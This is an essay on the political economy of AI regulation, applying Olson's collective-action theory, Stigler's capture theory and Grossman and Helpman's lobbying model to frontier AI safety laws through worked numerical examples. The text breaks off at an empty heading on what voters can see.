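# Concentrated gains and diffuse risks in the political economy of AI regulation

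## The argument and what it predicts

The political economy of AI regulation concerns who gains and who loses from rules on artificial intelligence, and how those gains and losses affect whether the rules become law. Much of the debate is about frontier AI, meaning the most capable models at a given time and the companies that build them. Some researchers, officials and company heads think such models could cause a catastrophe, for instance by helping someone make a biological weapon, by disabling infrastructure, or by acting against human interests in ways nobody can stop. Rules could lower that risk at some cost to the companies. Whether governments will adopt them depends partly on politics, and one old theory gives reason for pessimism.

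The economist Mancur Olson set it out in 1965 in *The Logic of Collective Action*, a book about why small groups with a lot to gain tend to organise and large groups tend not to. Six years later another economist, George Stigler, argued that industries usually get hold of the regulation that governs them and turn it to their own benefit. Together, these ideas give an argument about AI in five steps:

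1. Catastrophic AI risk is partly an externality. A company that takes the risk bears only part of the loss if things go wrong.
2. Governments could correct this with liability, taxes or safety rules.
3. Such measures need political support, since somebody has to pass them and then enforce them.
4. The companies and investors who would pay for the rules are few and organised. The people who would be safer number in the billions and are not.
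5. So the correction comes late, or in a weak form, or never.

### From the risk to the missing law

An externality is a cost or benefit of an activity that falls on people other than those who decide on it. For example, a factory owner pays for wages and coal, but not for the neighbours' washing that the smoke dirties. The economist Arthur Pigou proposed a tax equal to the damage. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) applies this idea to AI and points out that a tax set below the true harm leaves part of the externality in place. This is a serious difficulty for AI because nobody has a reliable estimate of the expected harm of an AI catastrophe.

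The first step includes the word "partly" because executives and engineers would die in an extinction along with everyone else, which gives them some reason of their own to be careful. But they would receive a large part of the gain if the gamble succeeds and bear only a tiny part of the total loss if it fails.

The size of the possible damage limits how well liability can deter AI companies. A proposal in Lawfare, a US publication on law and national security, gives three reasons why these companies spend too little on safety: the damages could exceed everything a company owns, rivals are racing each other, and law moves more slowly than the technology. It would make frontier companies jointly liable for whatever a bankrupt member of the industry cannot pay, which would also give them a reason to monitor one another. Even joint liability would fail in the case of extinction, since no one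 would be left to pay. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) therefore proposes that companies put down a deposit before they deploy a system, and forfeit it if they deploy without an independent safety certificate, whether or not any harm follows. In the paper's model, a larger deposit raises the payoff a company needs for deployment to be worthwhile. Each of these corrections would need a legislature or a regulator to adopt it.

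Safety from an AI catastrophe is a public good because people benefit from it whether or not they contributed to it, and one person's benefit leaves no less for others. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2025) treats it as one on a global scale. Public goods invite free riding, which means leaving others to provide something that one will enjoy anyway. For example, a householder who doesn't contribute to a street lamp still walks home in its light. Labs can free ride too, because a lab that keeps training while its rivals pause gets both the added safety and the lead. After a 2023 open letter asked labs to pause, the philosopher Tim Juvshik drew on the same idea in *AI exemplifies the ‘free rider’ problem* and concluded that the problem calls for regulation.

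Free riding hurts diffuse interests far more than concentrated ones. A concentrated interest is a small group whose members each have a large stake in a policy. A diffuse interest is a large group whose members each hold a tiny part of the total stake, even if that part matters a great deal to them. For example, a quota on imported sugar adds pennies to each household's grocery bill and millions to the income of a few growers, so the growers hire lobbyists while shoppers don't even write letters about it.

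The imbalance is made worse because losses from regulation are easier to measure than benefits. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) draws this lesson from European data-protection law, which, by one estimate it cites, cut technology firms' profits by about 2.1 per cent without reducing their sales. A firm can find such a loss in its accounts and send a lobbyist to complain about it. Benefits such as an averted catastrophe appear in nobody's accounts, so they have no such advocate.

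In the United States, an organised interest can use a super PAC, a political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not coordinate that spending with candidates. Built In's *These Super PACs Are Plotting an AI Regulation Showdown in 2026* reports that the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, are among the backers of one called Leading the Future. One of its aims is preemption, in which federal law overrides state laws on the same subject. Gizmodo's *There’s an AI Industry Civil War Brewing in D.C* reports that the super PAC's advocacy arm announced a $10 million campaign for a federal framework that would displace stricter state rules.

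Besides winning votes on laws, an industry can prevail through regulatory capture, which bends rules or regulators towards the industry's interest and against the public's. *Against AI regulatory capture* (2026), an opinion column in The Alpena News, gives the example of the Civil Aeronautics Board, the former US airline regulator, which never let a new major carrier into the market in 40 years. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) notes that capture can happen without bribery. Officials who do not understand a technology ask the people who do, and those people mostly work for the companies.

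The diffuse side has votes, but whether it uses them depends on salience, which is how much attention the public gives an issue compared with other issues. People test their smoke alarms in the week after a fire on their street, although the alarms mattered just as much the month before.

### Who has applied the argument to AI

The Stanford political economist Steven Callander gives the fullest version of the argument in *Regulating AI* (2025). He follows Olson in advising anyone who wants to predict a policy to weigh the interest groups on either side and pay less attention to polls. A politician can safely ignore voters who are unaware of an issue or who won't base their vote on it.

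Callander adds that timing matters, because policymakers mostly learn what harm a technology does by watching people use it. But that use also makes the industry grow and gain political power, so by the time officials know which rules they want, the industry may be able to block them. Callander calls this "a race between policymakers and the rise of a new interest group". How much power an industry gains from its size depends on how many votes it and its suppliers hold, where those votes are, how much sympathy the public has for the industry, and money. The chapter is theoretical and contains no data on AI lobbying, but it cites the cryptocurrency industry, which became the largest political contributor of the 2024 US election cycle.

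Other sources make the same case more bluntly. Just Security's *The Tragedy of AI Governance* argues that the actors with the most power to rein in AI are the least willing to do so, while those who most want it done have little power. It adds that most governments are also reluctant because they fear driving innovation abroad. *AI's Lobbying Surge and Public Safety*, from the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, describes the people working on AI's harms as few but growing in number, with far less money than the industry.

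The law professor Gregory Dickinson accepts these premises but draws the opposite conclusion, that legislatures should legislate less. In *Law Proofing the Future*, Dickinson (2026) expects the biggest companies to write the rules that are supposed to restrain them, so that the real alternative to the status quo is "whatever Google might wish the law to be". Dickinson's main example is California's 2018 privacy act. A wealthy property developer had threatened to put a strict measure on the ballot, legislators hurried through a bill to head it off, and industry lobbyists worked to soften the bill rather than kill it. The example only partly supports Dickinson's conclusion, because by Dickinson's own account the act did expand users' rights, and the developer had forced the issue onto the agenda on behalf of millions of people who had not organised.

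Tabarrok (2024), in *AI Regulation is Unsafe*, applies the argument to existential risk. Tabarrok grants that AI companies impose large externalities, but thinks governments have worse incentives: most of the harm from an extinction falls outside any one country's borders and after the next election, and governments favour small, well-organised groups and military advantage. One commenter, tlevin, replied that this shows only what governments do by default, and named the Clean Air Act and the bans on leaded petrol as rules that worked. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, answered that advocates of regulation already know about regulatory capture and want to try anyway, because "worlds that don't regulate AGI are even more doomed". (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do roughly any mental work a person can.) The two sides mostly agree about how interest groups behave,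 but disagree about how bad the unregulated outcome would be.

Their quarrel exposes an ambiguity in the fifth step. Companies with a concentrated interest may want no law at all, or a law that suits them. The R Street Institute, a think tank, worries about the second possibility. It invokes the "Bootlegger and Baptist" theory, named after two groups that favoured bans on selling alcohol, the bootleggers for profit and the Baptists on principle. The institute thinks safety advocates could supply the principle for rules that mainly protect large AI companies from small ones. The law professor Zephyr Teachout has a similar suspicion but comes from another political direction. In The Capitol Forum's *The AI Industry Wants Out of the Law* (2026), Teachout writes that AI companies, while warning of catastrophe, have asked for preemption of state laws, a regulator for AI alone, and immunity from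 laws against collusion.

The companies that would bear the costs of regulation don't all oppose it either. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asks for binding rules. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei (2026) proposes that frontier models be tested and audited, as aircraft are, and that the government block or reverse the release of any that fail. This could be Bootlegger behaviour. It could also be expected of a company in a race, since a rule that binds every competitor hurts it less than holding back alone. Either way, the industry is less united than the simple argument assumes, and Callander thinks a politically divided industry would be the easiest kind to govern.

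### Two meanings of a small share

The claim that each member of the public "bears a small share" of AI risk can mean two things. One is that each person's share of the total loss is small. If a catastrophe threatens eight billion people, each bears one eight-billionth of the loss, just as each shopper pays a tiny part of the cost of the sugar quota.

The other concerns how much each person stands to lose, and here the two cases differ, because the shopper loses pennies while a person in a catastrophe may lose their own life and their children's lives.

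Suppose, for illustration, that the quota costs a shopper $5 a year, a safety law would be worth $5,000 to the same person, and a $20 donation raises the chance of winning either fight by one in ten million. The donation's expected return is then $0.0000005 for the quota and $0.0005 for the safety law. The second return is a thousand times larger but still far below $20, so someone who thinks only of themselves would not donate. People can therefore have reason to free ride even when their lives are at stake, because one contribution barely changes the result.

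People who are already voting need no extra effort to punish a politician over AI. Few would change their vote over the price of sugar, but more might over their own survival, and the politicians Callander describes attend to the issues that decide votes. So the comparison with sugar quotas probably understates what the public could do about AI once it paid attention.

Much then depends on whether people feel that they personally have something at stake. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, name several reasons why they may not: people avoid thinking about death, they misjudge exponential growth, and they have nothing in their own lives to relate the threat to. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives a comparison from early 2026. PauseAI, a group that campaigns on extinction risk, drew about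 300 people to a protest in London, its largest ever. A petition against one proposed data centre in a small Pennsylvania town drew more than 1,800 signatures and stopped the project. The post attributes the difference to the extinction message. Olson's theory would explain it just as well, because the residents of one town are a small group with a visible stake and a nearby official to press, and signing a petition takes less effort than marching.

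People's interest in staying alive can also be a reason to oppose strict rules. In the discussion of Tabarrok's essay, Matthew Barnett argued that delaying AI would cost the lives of people it might have saved. About 0.7 per cent of people die in a normal year, so by Barnett's reckoning a one-year pause would have to cut the risk of catastrophe by at least 0.7 percentage points to be worth it for those now alive. This calculation generously assumes that AI would end ordinary deaths as soon as it arrived. Kokotajlo thought a well-timed pause would exceed that threshold by ten percentage points or more, but Barnett doubted it. The diffuse public has a stake in AI's benefits as well as its dangers, so its members might not agree on regulation even if they did organise.

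### Three predictions

The argument is worth testing only if some evidence could count against it. It yields three predictions.

1. **Industry organises far more than the public does.** Companies should have more lobbyists, more money and better access to officials than the groups that speak for people at risk. Safety groups that matched the industry for any length of time would be evidence against this, although it would matter whether their money came from millions of small donors or from a few rich patrons. Patrons can make up for free riding without ending it.

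2. **Law lags behind what the public wants.** A lag alone proves little, because law trails most new technologies, and legislators may be honestly unsure which rules would work. The more telling pattern would be a long delay on measures that the public favours and the industry opposes, next to quick action on measures that the industry does not mind.

3. **The lag shrinks when attention rises and returns when attention fades.** Governments' own interest has already swung widely. Whittlestone, in *Doing AI safety policy when governments aren’t interested*, contrasts Britain's AI Safety Summit of November 2023 with its successor in Paris in early 2025, which dropped "safety" from its name and where the US vice president, JD Vance, announced that safety was not what he had come to talk about. Laws that passed while hardly anyone was watching would tell against the prediction, and so would strict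 laws that kept their force long after the public had moved on. Its believers also disagree about timing. *The Flood*, an essay on AI politics, describes a safety coalition that turns down early deals because it expects growing attention to bring better ones. If Callander is right about the race, the industry is growing stronger in the meantime, and the same burst of public alarm will buy less law each year.

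## Formal models of why small groups out-organise large ones

Economists have built several models of why producers such as sugar growers tend to win policy disputes against consumers. In all of them, small groups organise more easily than large ones. The models differ over how much this matters when politicians also want votes, and the best-known attempt to measure this effect found that the US government gives surprisingly little weight to campaign money.

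### Olson's condition

Suppose a group wants something that benefits every member as soon as anyone pays for it, such as a tariff or the defeat of a bill. It costs C and is worth V to the whole group, and one member receives a fraction F of that value. If this member pays for it alone, the member gains FV and loses C. In Olson's analysis, a self-interested member pays alone only if

FV > C

Suppose the good costs $100 and is worth $1,000 to the group. In a group of five equal members, each gains $200, so any one of them would pay the whole $100 rather than go without. In a group of 1,000, each gains only $1, so nobody pays and the group misses out on a net gain of $900.

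Olson calls a group "privileged" if at least one member meets the condition. Such a group will probably get some of what it wants, but less than would be best for it. The member who pays stops when the next dollar would bring that member less than a dollar, even though it would still bring a group of five equal members about $5. If the members are unequal, the largest tends to pay and the others free-ride. Trade policy offers some support for this. Bombardini starts from the observation that industries whose firms differ more in size get more protection from imports, much as concentrated industries do. A very large firm may find lobbying worthwhile even if its smaller rivals contribute nothing.

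In somewhat larger groups no member would pay alone, but the members can still bargain and notice who hasn't paid. Once a group is so large that nobody notices one missing contribution, Olson thought it needed a selective incentive, which is a reward only for those who contribute or a penalty only for those who don't. Trade unions made membership a condition of employment, and farm organisations sold their members cheap insurance. Their lobbying was then a by-product of their other business. In *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), Stigler remarked that nobody had tested this idea empirically. The idea is of little help to campaigners for AI safety, who may be able to sell insurance or magazines but cannot withhold the safety itself from people who never joined.

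### Stigler, Peltzman and Becker

Olson's condition explains who will ask for a favour, but not why a politician grants it. Stigler treated regulation as something that industries buy from political parties with votes and with resources such as campaign contributions and fund-raising. If a representative refuses favours to ten industries, all ten will work to elect someone more obliging. The people who pay for those favours are hard to assemble into a coalition because each policy costs them only a little.

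Voters are also in a poor position to object. A traveller who prefers trains to planes can express that preference with every ticket bought, but votes only once every few years and on all issues at once. Learning about each issue takes more effort than it is worth to the voter. Stigler concluded that the political system acts on the strong preferences of majorities and on many strong preferences of minorities, but tends to "disregard the lesser preferences of majorities and minorities". The system might therefore act on AI safety, since people strongly prefer to stay alive, though their preference for a particular bill about model testing may be weak.

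Stigler tested the theory on the weight limits that US states set for trucks in the early 1930s. He expected looser limits where many farmers owned trucks, where railways carried freight too far for trucks to compete, and where the roads were good. All three predictions held, and together these factors explained about half of the variation among states in the limits for four-wheel trucks and a quarter for six-wheel trucks. A second test, on when states began to license occupations, gave weaker results. An occupation's size and concentration in cities explained little, and more than half of the estimated effects were statistically insignificant. However, states with many livestock were later to license vets, who sell to livestock farmers able to organise against higher fees.

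Stigler also proposed that any industry with enough political power will try to keep new rivals out. Dickinson's fear that the largest technology companies will write AI law for themselves builds on Stigler's article. But Stigler's data suggest that politics can also favour small firms. When the US government shared out oil import quotas in 1959, the smallest refiners received quotas equal to 11.4 per cent of their daily input and the largest only 3.8 per cent. Small firms have owners and employees who vote, so they may have more influence in a legislature than in the market.

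Peltzman (1989), in *The Economic Theory of Regulation after a Decade of Deregulation*, names Peltzman's own 1976 article and Gary Becker's 1983 article as the major later developments of the theory. In Peltzman's 1976 model, a regulator sets a price and wants support from both producers, who prefer a high price, and consumers, who prefer a low one. The regulator raises the price until a further rise would lose as much support among consumers as it gains among producers. This price is below the one a monopolist would choose, because near the monopoly price a small cut barely reduces producers' profits but consumers still notice it. For AI, the model suggests a diluted safety law where Stigler's might suggest none, provided that some voters can tell the difference.

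In Becker's model, groups press for subsidies or against taxes, and policy depends on how much pressure each produces, not on a regulator's own aims. A group's success depends on how well it controls free riding compared with its opponents, so even a badly organised group can win against one that is organised even worse.

Becker's main addition concerns waste, which economists call deadweight cost. Suppose a policy takes $100 from taxpayers and delivers $70 to a favoured industry, with the other $30 lost because people change their behaviour to avoid the tax. If the waste rises to $60, the industry receives only $40, so it has less reason to lobby for each $100 taken. Taxpayers have more reason to resist because they lose more for each dollar the industry receives. Policies that correct a market failure have an advantage because their winners gain more than their losers lose.

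This model is the most hopeful one for AI regulation. If a safety law is worth three times what it costs, its supporters have three times as much at stake as its opponents. But this advantage helps only if the supporters can turn their stake into pressure, and Olson's condition gives reason to doubt that they can.

### Grossman and Helpman's weights

Grossman and Helpman (1992), in *Protection For Sale*, made the trade between money and votes explicit. Their paper, which a journal published in 1994, is about tariffs, but the structure fits any policy with organised losers or winners. Each organised group tells the government how much it will contribute under every policy the government might choose. The government then picks the policy that gives the highest value of

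G = C + aW

Here C is total contributions and W is the total welfare of everyone in the country, including the industries' owners. The number a is how many dollars of contributions the government values as much as one dollar of welfare. If a = 2, the government would give up $2 of contributions to spare the country a $1 loss.

A group that gains $1 million more from one policy than from another will offer up to $1 million more for it, so contributions rise and fall dollar for dollar with the welfare of organised groups. If the government gives total welfare a weight of a relative to contributions, it values a dollar of gain at 1 + a when the group is organised and at a when it is not, because only organised groups' gains also raise contributions.

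The advantage of being organised shrinks as a grows. When a is 0, unorganised people count for nothing. When a is 1, an organised person's dollar counts twice as much as anyone else's, and when a is 50, it counts only 2 per cent more. The advantage also disappears if everyone is organised. Goldberg and Maggi (1999) point out in *Protection for Sale* that if every industry had a lobby and every citizen belonged to one, the lobbies' demands would cancel out and the government would choose free trade.

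### Estimates of a and why they are puzzling

Because the model ties tariffs to things that economists can measure, they can work backwards to a. Gawande, Krishna and Olarreaga, in *What Governments Maximize and Why*, use a simple version in which every industry has a lobby but the lobbies' members are a tiny part of the population. The tariff on a product then satisfies

t / (1 + t) = (1/a) × (X/M) / e

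where t is the tariff rate, X is domestic output, M is imports, and e is the percentage by which imports fall when their price rises by 1 per cent. An industry with large output has more to gain from a tariff, and a high e means that the tariff does more damage. As an illustration, take a product with a tariff of 5 per cent, domestic output four times as large as imports, and an e of 1.5. These figures imply that a is 56. If the tariff were 50 per cent, a would be 8. Low tariffs in a country with powerful industries suggest a government that is hard to buy.

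Estimates of a, the weight a government puts on welfare relative to contributions, are high for the United States because its trade barriers are low. Goldberg and Maggi used data on quotas, anti-dumping duties and similar barriers in 107 manufacturing industries in 1983. They estimated the government's weight on welfare at about 0.98 and its weight on contributions at about 0.02, so a was roughly 50. In the working-paper version, Goldberg and Maggi (1997) gave a range of 50 to 88 and called it "surprisingly high". Ederington and Minier (2008), in *Reconsidering the empirical evidence on the Grossman-Helpman model of endogenous protection*, report a coefficient of 0.0003 from another early test, by Gawande and Bandyopadhyay. That coefficient implies that a is roughly 3,000.

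Estimates for poorer countries are far lower. Among the 54 countries that Gawande and colleagues studied, *a* was 0.06 in Nepal, 0.17 in Ethiopia and 2.72 in India. The United States was near the top. Dutoit, Grether and Olarreaga used a different method for India and found that its government gave contributions a third of the weight it gave welfare, or an *a* of about 3. They consider this estimate more plausible than the US figures.

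High values of *a* are awkward for a theory about buying policy, because they imply that contributions have little influence on the government. They are also hard to square with the modest size of political contributions. In the model, a lobby must pay the government at least *a* times the net harm that its favoured policy does to the country. With *a* = 50, a tariff that costs the country $100 million on balance would require $5 billion in contributions. If politicians grant such favours for much less, *a* must be small, even though low tariffs suggest that it is high.

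Goldberg and Maggi think the high value reflects how open the United States was to trade. On average, the barriers they studied covered only 13 per cent of an industry's imports. Even so, they could reject the hypothesis that the government cared about welfare alone. Their results also imply, oddly, that 84 to 88 per cent of Americans belonged to a group with a lobby, in which case Olson's unorganised majority would hardly exist. But the margin of error was very wide, in one version running from 41 per cent to an impossible 126 per cent.

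Other economists doubt that the tests measure *a* at all. Every manufacturing industry in the US data made political contributions, so taken literally, the model would class them all as organised, and researchers had to choose a cut-off to create an unorganised group. Ederington and Minier add that the model predicts import subsidies in unorganised industries, but those industries were protected. They also show that if a government can subsidise production directly, the model predicts no tariffs. *Selling 'Protection for Sale'* tries to explain why empirical studies claim to support the model when the wider body of trade theory the model belongs to seems to conflict sharply with reality. Imai, Katayama and Krishna (2006), in *Protection for Sale or Surge Protection?*, raise the possibility that the standard test would favour the model even if protection were not for sale.

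Contributions may also be the wrong measure of influence. *Investing in Influence* models interest groups that win through persuasion at several levels of government, with policy moving systematically away from what the majority wants. An industry that can convince officials that a rule is unworkable does not need to pay them to drop it.

So neither 50 nor 3,000 is a safe guide to how Congress will handle AI. The differences between countries may be more informative. Gawande and colleagues found that governments put more weight on welfare where more of the population is informed, and less where advertising sways voters more effectively. If that carries over from tariffs to AI, governments could give the public's welfare little weight on an obscure bill and much more on a well-known one.

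### A worked example

In an example with illustrative numbers, a safety bill would cost five AI firms $20 billion each. It would also cut the risk of death for each of 330 million US residents by 1 in 10,000.

Economists value such a cut by what people pay for small reductions in risk. If 10,000 people each pay $1,000 to remove a 1-in-10,000 risk, they have together paid $10 million to prevent one expected death, which economists call a value per statistical life of $10 million. At that value, the bill is worth $1,000 to each resident and $330 billion to all of them. The firms' combined loss is $100 billion, so the bill would leave the country $230 billion better off.

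Now suppose a $50 million campaign, for or against, moves the chance of passage by 5 percentage points. An opposing campaign is worth 5 per cent of $20 billion, or $1 billion, to each firm. That is 20 times its cost, so any one of the five would pay for it alone, which makes them a privileged group.

A supporting campaign is worth $16.5 billion to the public, 330 times its cost. Each resident's equal share of that cost would be about 15 cents. But one resident's 15 cents raises the chance of passage by only about 1.5 in ten billion, which is worth $0.00000015 to that resident. A firm gets back $20 for every dollar it spends, while a resident gets back a ten-thousandth of a cent.

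A larger risk does not solve this problem. If a life is worth $10 million, a bill that cut each resident's risk of death by 1 in 100 would be worth $100,000 to each, yet a dollar would still return only a hundredth of a cent. Even a bill that saved every resident from certain death would return only one cent on the dollar.

A little concern for strangers changes the result much more. The public gains $330 for each dollar spent, so a donor who values a stranger's benefit at 1/330 of their own has reason to give. If the donor also counts the losses of the firms' owners, the fraction rises to 1/230. The size of the risk matters here, because a risk 100 times larger requires only 1/100 as much concern. The table shows how the results change with the risk, excluding the owners' losses.

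| Cut in each resident's risk of death | Value to all residents | Return to a selfish resident per $1 given | Weight on each stranger that justifies giving | Bill passes in Grossman and Helpman's model if a exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 20,000 | $165 billion | $0.0000005 | 1/165 | 1.54 |
| 1 in 10,000 | $330 billion | $0.000001 | 1/330 | 0.43 |
| 1 in 1,000 | $3.3 trillion | $0.00001 | 1/3,300 | 0.03 |
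| 1 in 100 | $33 trillion | $0.0001 | 1/33,000 | 0.003 |

The last column treats the firms as organised and the residents as unorganised. In the original example, the government counts the firms' loss as (1 + a) × $100 billion and the residents' gain as a × $330 billion. The weighted gain is larger than the weighted loss if a exceeds 100/230, or about 0.43. The estimates of a for Nepal and Ethiopia are below this, and those for India and the United States are well above it. With a = 50, a government would pass any safety bill whose benefits exceeded its costs by more than 2 per cent. So if the US estimates held for AI, the pessimistic argument would be wrong there, however badly the public was organised.

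The difficulty about small contributions is greater here. To block the bill, the firms would have to pay the government at least a × $230 billion. If $50 million were enough, a could be no higher than about 0.0002.

Organising part of the public would also help the bill pass. Even if a were 0, meaning that the government cared only about contributions, the bill would pass if just over 30 per cent of residents belonged to a lobby that bid what the bill was worth to them, because their gain would exceed the firms' $100 billion. The lobby would have to get 100 million people to bid honestly, which is the problem Olson described.

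### How far the assumptions hold

The example assumes that each dollar has the same effect, but the first lobbyists and advertisements probably achieve more than later ones. If the effect were constant at any scale, a firm could guarantee a $20 billion saving by spending $1 billion to move the chance of passage by 100 points. With diminishing effects, a firm acting alone would stop when another $50 million moved the chance by less than a quarter of a point, while five firms acting together would continue until it moved the chance by less than a twentieth of a point.

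Diminishing returns help whoever has spent least, which may be the safety side, but they don't make giving worthwhile for a selfish donor, whose first dollar would have to be a million times as effective as the average dollar in the example. Effects can also come in jumps, as when a legislator ignores a campaign until it reaches a certain size. Some of Olson's critics think a few early contributors can draw in the rest in such cases.

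The value of one side's spending also depends on how much the other side spends. A common model is a contest in which each side's chance of winning equals its share of the total effort. If each side acts as one player, their chances in equilibrium are proportional to their stakes. The public, with $330 billion at stake against the firms' $100 billion, would win about 77 per cent of the time. If everyone acts alone and selfishly, each side's effort depends on its member with the most to gain. The contest is then between one firm with $20 billion at stake and one resident with $1,000, and the public's chance is about 1 in 20 million. The two results assume the same bill and preferences and differ only in how the sides are organised.

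Self-interest is the assumption most likely to be wrong in a way that helps the public. People give to charities that will never help them, and valuing a stranger's gain at 1/330 of one's own takes only modest altruism. The number of other people a campaign would save doesn't matter to a selfish donor, but each extra person makes the campaign more worthwhile to a slightly altruistic one. A rich donor with a weight just above 1/330 would pay for the whole $50 million campaign. One such patron turns 330 million residents into a privileged group, although the patron then decides the campaign's demands.

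If the bill cut each resident's risk by less than about 1 in 33,000, its benefits would be smaller than the firms' losses and it would fail at any value of *a*. Because a bill's benefit is harder to measure than its cost, an industry can weaken support by casting doubt on the benefit. However, the example counts only US residents, who are about 4 per cent of the people a global catastrophe would threaten. Counting everyone would make the bill look far better to an altruist, but would not affect a government that cares only about its own voters.

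The example also separates firms from residents too sharply, since many residents own shares through their pensions. If all 330 million residents owned the firms equally, the bill would cost each about $303 and still provide each with $1,000 of safety. Actual ownership is far less equal, and the people who run the firms often hold large stakes.

An AI executive's own risk of dying in a catastrophe may not outweigh their financial stake in defeating a safety bill. Suppose an executive owns 1 per cent of one firm and would lose $200 million if the bill passed. Very rich people can pay more to avoid risk, so suppose also that the executive values their own life at $1 billion, a hundred times the ordinary figure. If the bill cut their risk of death by 1 in 10,000, that reduction would be worth $100,000 to them. The bill would have to cut the risk by 20 percentage points before self-interest favoured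 it. An executive who believed it would do so, or who cared enough about other people, could support it. One who put the reduction at 1 in 10,000 would share the risk with everyone else but still have a strong financial incentive to lobby against the bill.

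## Theories of when large, unorganised groups win

In the contest model, the public wins the fight over a safety bill about 77 per cent of the time if it acts as one player, but only about once in 20 million tries if everyone acts alone and selfishly. Several theories explain how a large group can do better than the model predicts for selfish individuals. Some dispute that size is a handicap, while others accept that the public rarely organises and explain why politicians may serve it anyway.

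### Critical mass

In Olson's condition, FV > C, adding members shrinks each member's fraction F of the group's total gain V. This discourages contributors if V stays fixed, as when a group divides a sum of money. But protecting one more person doesn't leave less safety for the others. In the worked example, the bill is worth $1,000 to each resident whether it protects 100 people or 330 million, so V grows as fast as F shrinks.

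In *The Paradox of Group Size in Collective Action*, the sociologists Oliver and Marwell (1988) argue that the cost of cleaning up pollution rises with the number of polluters, but the cost of lobbying for a clean-up law does not. Campaigners pay only for the lobbying, so a potential donor can ignore how many other people will benefit. If one person in 100 is willing and able to pay for something the whole group wants, a group of 10 has about a 10 per cent chance of including such a person, a group of 100 has a 63 per cent chance, and a group of 1,000 is almost certain to include one.

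The same reasoning applies to the $50 million campaign for the safety bill. If one American in ten million would fund the campaign, a city of a million people would probably have no such donor, but the country would have about 33.

A larger group may even need fewer contributors. In another of Oliver and Marwell's examples, computer users want a $125 program and would give an average of $5 each. If all would give the same amount, it takes 25 of them to buy it. If some would give much more than others, it takes only the 15 most generous users in a group of 100, nine in a group of 1,000, and seven in a group of 10,000.

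Oliver and Marwell call such people a critical mass. They still have to find one another, but rich people tend to know other rich people, and activists join the same organisations. They can then pay for the staff and mailings that bring in small donations. On this view, a safety movement that depends on a few donors and full-time campaigners is normal, and its millions of free riders do it little harm. The movement may still be weaker than its opponents, though, and its size doesn't help if the cost is too high for even its keenest members.

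Ordinary people may also free ride less than Olson expected. In the laboratory experiments in *The Logic of Collective Action Revisited*, groups of up to 100 people were as good as small groups at providing a public good, even though each contribution made almost no difference. This result may not extend from a laboratory group of 100 to a national electorate.

### Esteban and Ray's condition

Critical mass depends on a few unusual people, but *Collective Action and the Group Size Paradox* (Esteban and Ray, 2001) shows that a large group can win even if its members are all alike and selfish. In the paper's version of the contest model, each member chooses how much effort to put towards winning a prize, taking everyone else's effort as given.

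The result depends on how quickly effort becomes more costly. An evening of phone calls to legislators costs most people little, but a hundredth evening costs them a lot. A hundred people can therefore provide a hundred evenings with much less pain than one person can. Each member of a large group does less than a member of a small one, but the total may be larger. Esteban and Ray find that a larger group has at least as good a chance as a smaller one if

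θ ≥ 1 − α

Here α is the percentage by which the cost of one more unit of effort rises when effort rises by 1 per cent. If α varies, the condition uses its lowest value. The term θ is the share of each member's prize that does not shrink as the group grows. It is 0 for a sum of money that the members split and 1 for a benefit they can all enjoy in full.

If α is above 1, larger groups do better even when they must split the prize, although each member gets less than a member of a small group. Olson's prediction is sure to hold only if α and θ are both 0. For AI safety, θ is close to 1, so any rise in the cost of effort gives a larger group the advantage.

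However, the model gives each group a prize of the same kind and size, apart from the effect of splitting it. In the worked example each firm has $20 billion at stake and each resident only $1,000. If the model allows for these unequal stakes and α is constant, the odds in the public's favour are

(330 million / 5)^(α/(1+α)) × ($1,000 / $20 billion)^(1/(1+α))

| How fast effort becomes costly (α) | Public's chance of winning |
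|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 20 million |
| 0.5 | 0.5% |
| 1 | 64% |
| 2 | 99.8% |

The public's chance of winning goes from negligible to near certain within a plausible range of α. But the table assumes that costs rise equally steeply for firms and residents. With α = 1, each firm would spend 36 million times as much as each resident, and its last dollar would be 36 million times as burdensome. Spending doesn't become that burdensome for large companies. Esteban and Ray themselves expect costs to rise less steeply for rich groups, which can give money, than for poor ones, which give time and have only 24 hours in a day.

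Suppose instead that a firm feels the full cost of every dollar it spends, while a resident finds the first cent painless but feels the full cost of the tenth dollar. The public's chance of winning is then about 1 in 500, which is 40,000 times better than before but still poor. Even this may be too high, because the model treats the first bit of effort as painless, while someone who wants to help pass an AI bill must first find out that it exists.

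### Wilson's four types of politics

The political scientist James Q. Wilson doubted that one theory could cover every kind of regulation. In the late 1970s, he sent students into government agencies to test ideas such as regulatory capture against what the agencies did, according to Contemporary Thinkers' page on *The Politics of Regulation*, the 1980 book that resulted. The Regulatory Review's *Jim Wilson* (2012) describes the typology he drew from this work, which sorts policies by whether their benefits and costs are concentrated or diffuse. The AI examples in the table are illustrations.

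| Benefits | Costs | Type of politics | Example from AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concentrated | Diffuse | Client | A tax break for data centres |
| Concentrated | Concentrated | Interest-group | Payments from AI companies to publishers |
| Diffuse | Diffuse | Majoritarian | Taxpayer funding for safety research |
| Diffuse | Concentrated | Entrepreneurial | Compulsory safety tests for frontier models |

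Olson's pessimism fits client politics best, because the winners lobby and the losers hardly notice. Safety rules belong to entrepreneurial politics, where the reverse is true. Such rules can still pass if a policy entrepreneur takes them up, meaning a politician, official or activist who works to put a neglected issue on the agenda. The entrepreneur may want votes, fame or a safer world. A senator who becomes known for AI safety benefits greatly from the effort, even though each voter benefits very little.

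The political scientist Charles Cameron, in the teaching chapter *Assessing the Lay of the Land*, objects that politics helps to determine who bears a policy's costs, so the costs cannot fully explain the politics. For example, either AI companies or taxpayers could pay for safety tests, and the choice would move the policy from one row of the table to another. Cameron therefore sorts policies by which side is organised. This makes it clearer that the entrepreneur's task is to organise the supporters, so that an organised industry no longer faces an unorganised public. By Cameron's figures, the number of public-interest groups in a directory of Washington lobbyists more than doubled between 1981 and 2006, but they still made up only 4 per cent of the organisations listed.

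Wilson's theory is hard to use for forecasts because it doesn't specify when a policy entrepreneur will appear. It does imply that counting lobbyists is not enough to forecast what will happen to an AI bill, since one determined committee chair could matter more than a hundred campaigners.

### What voters can see

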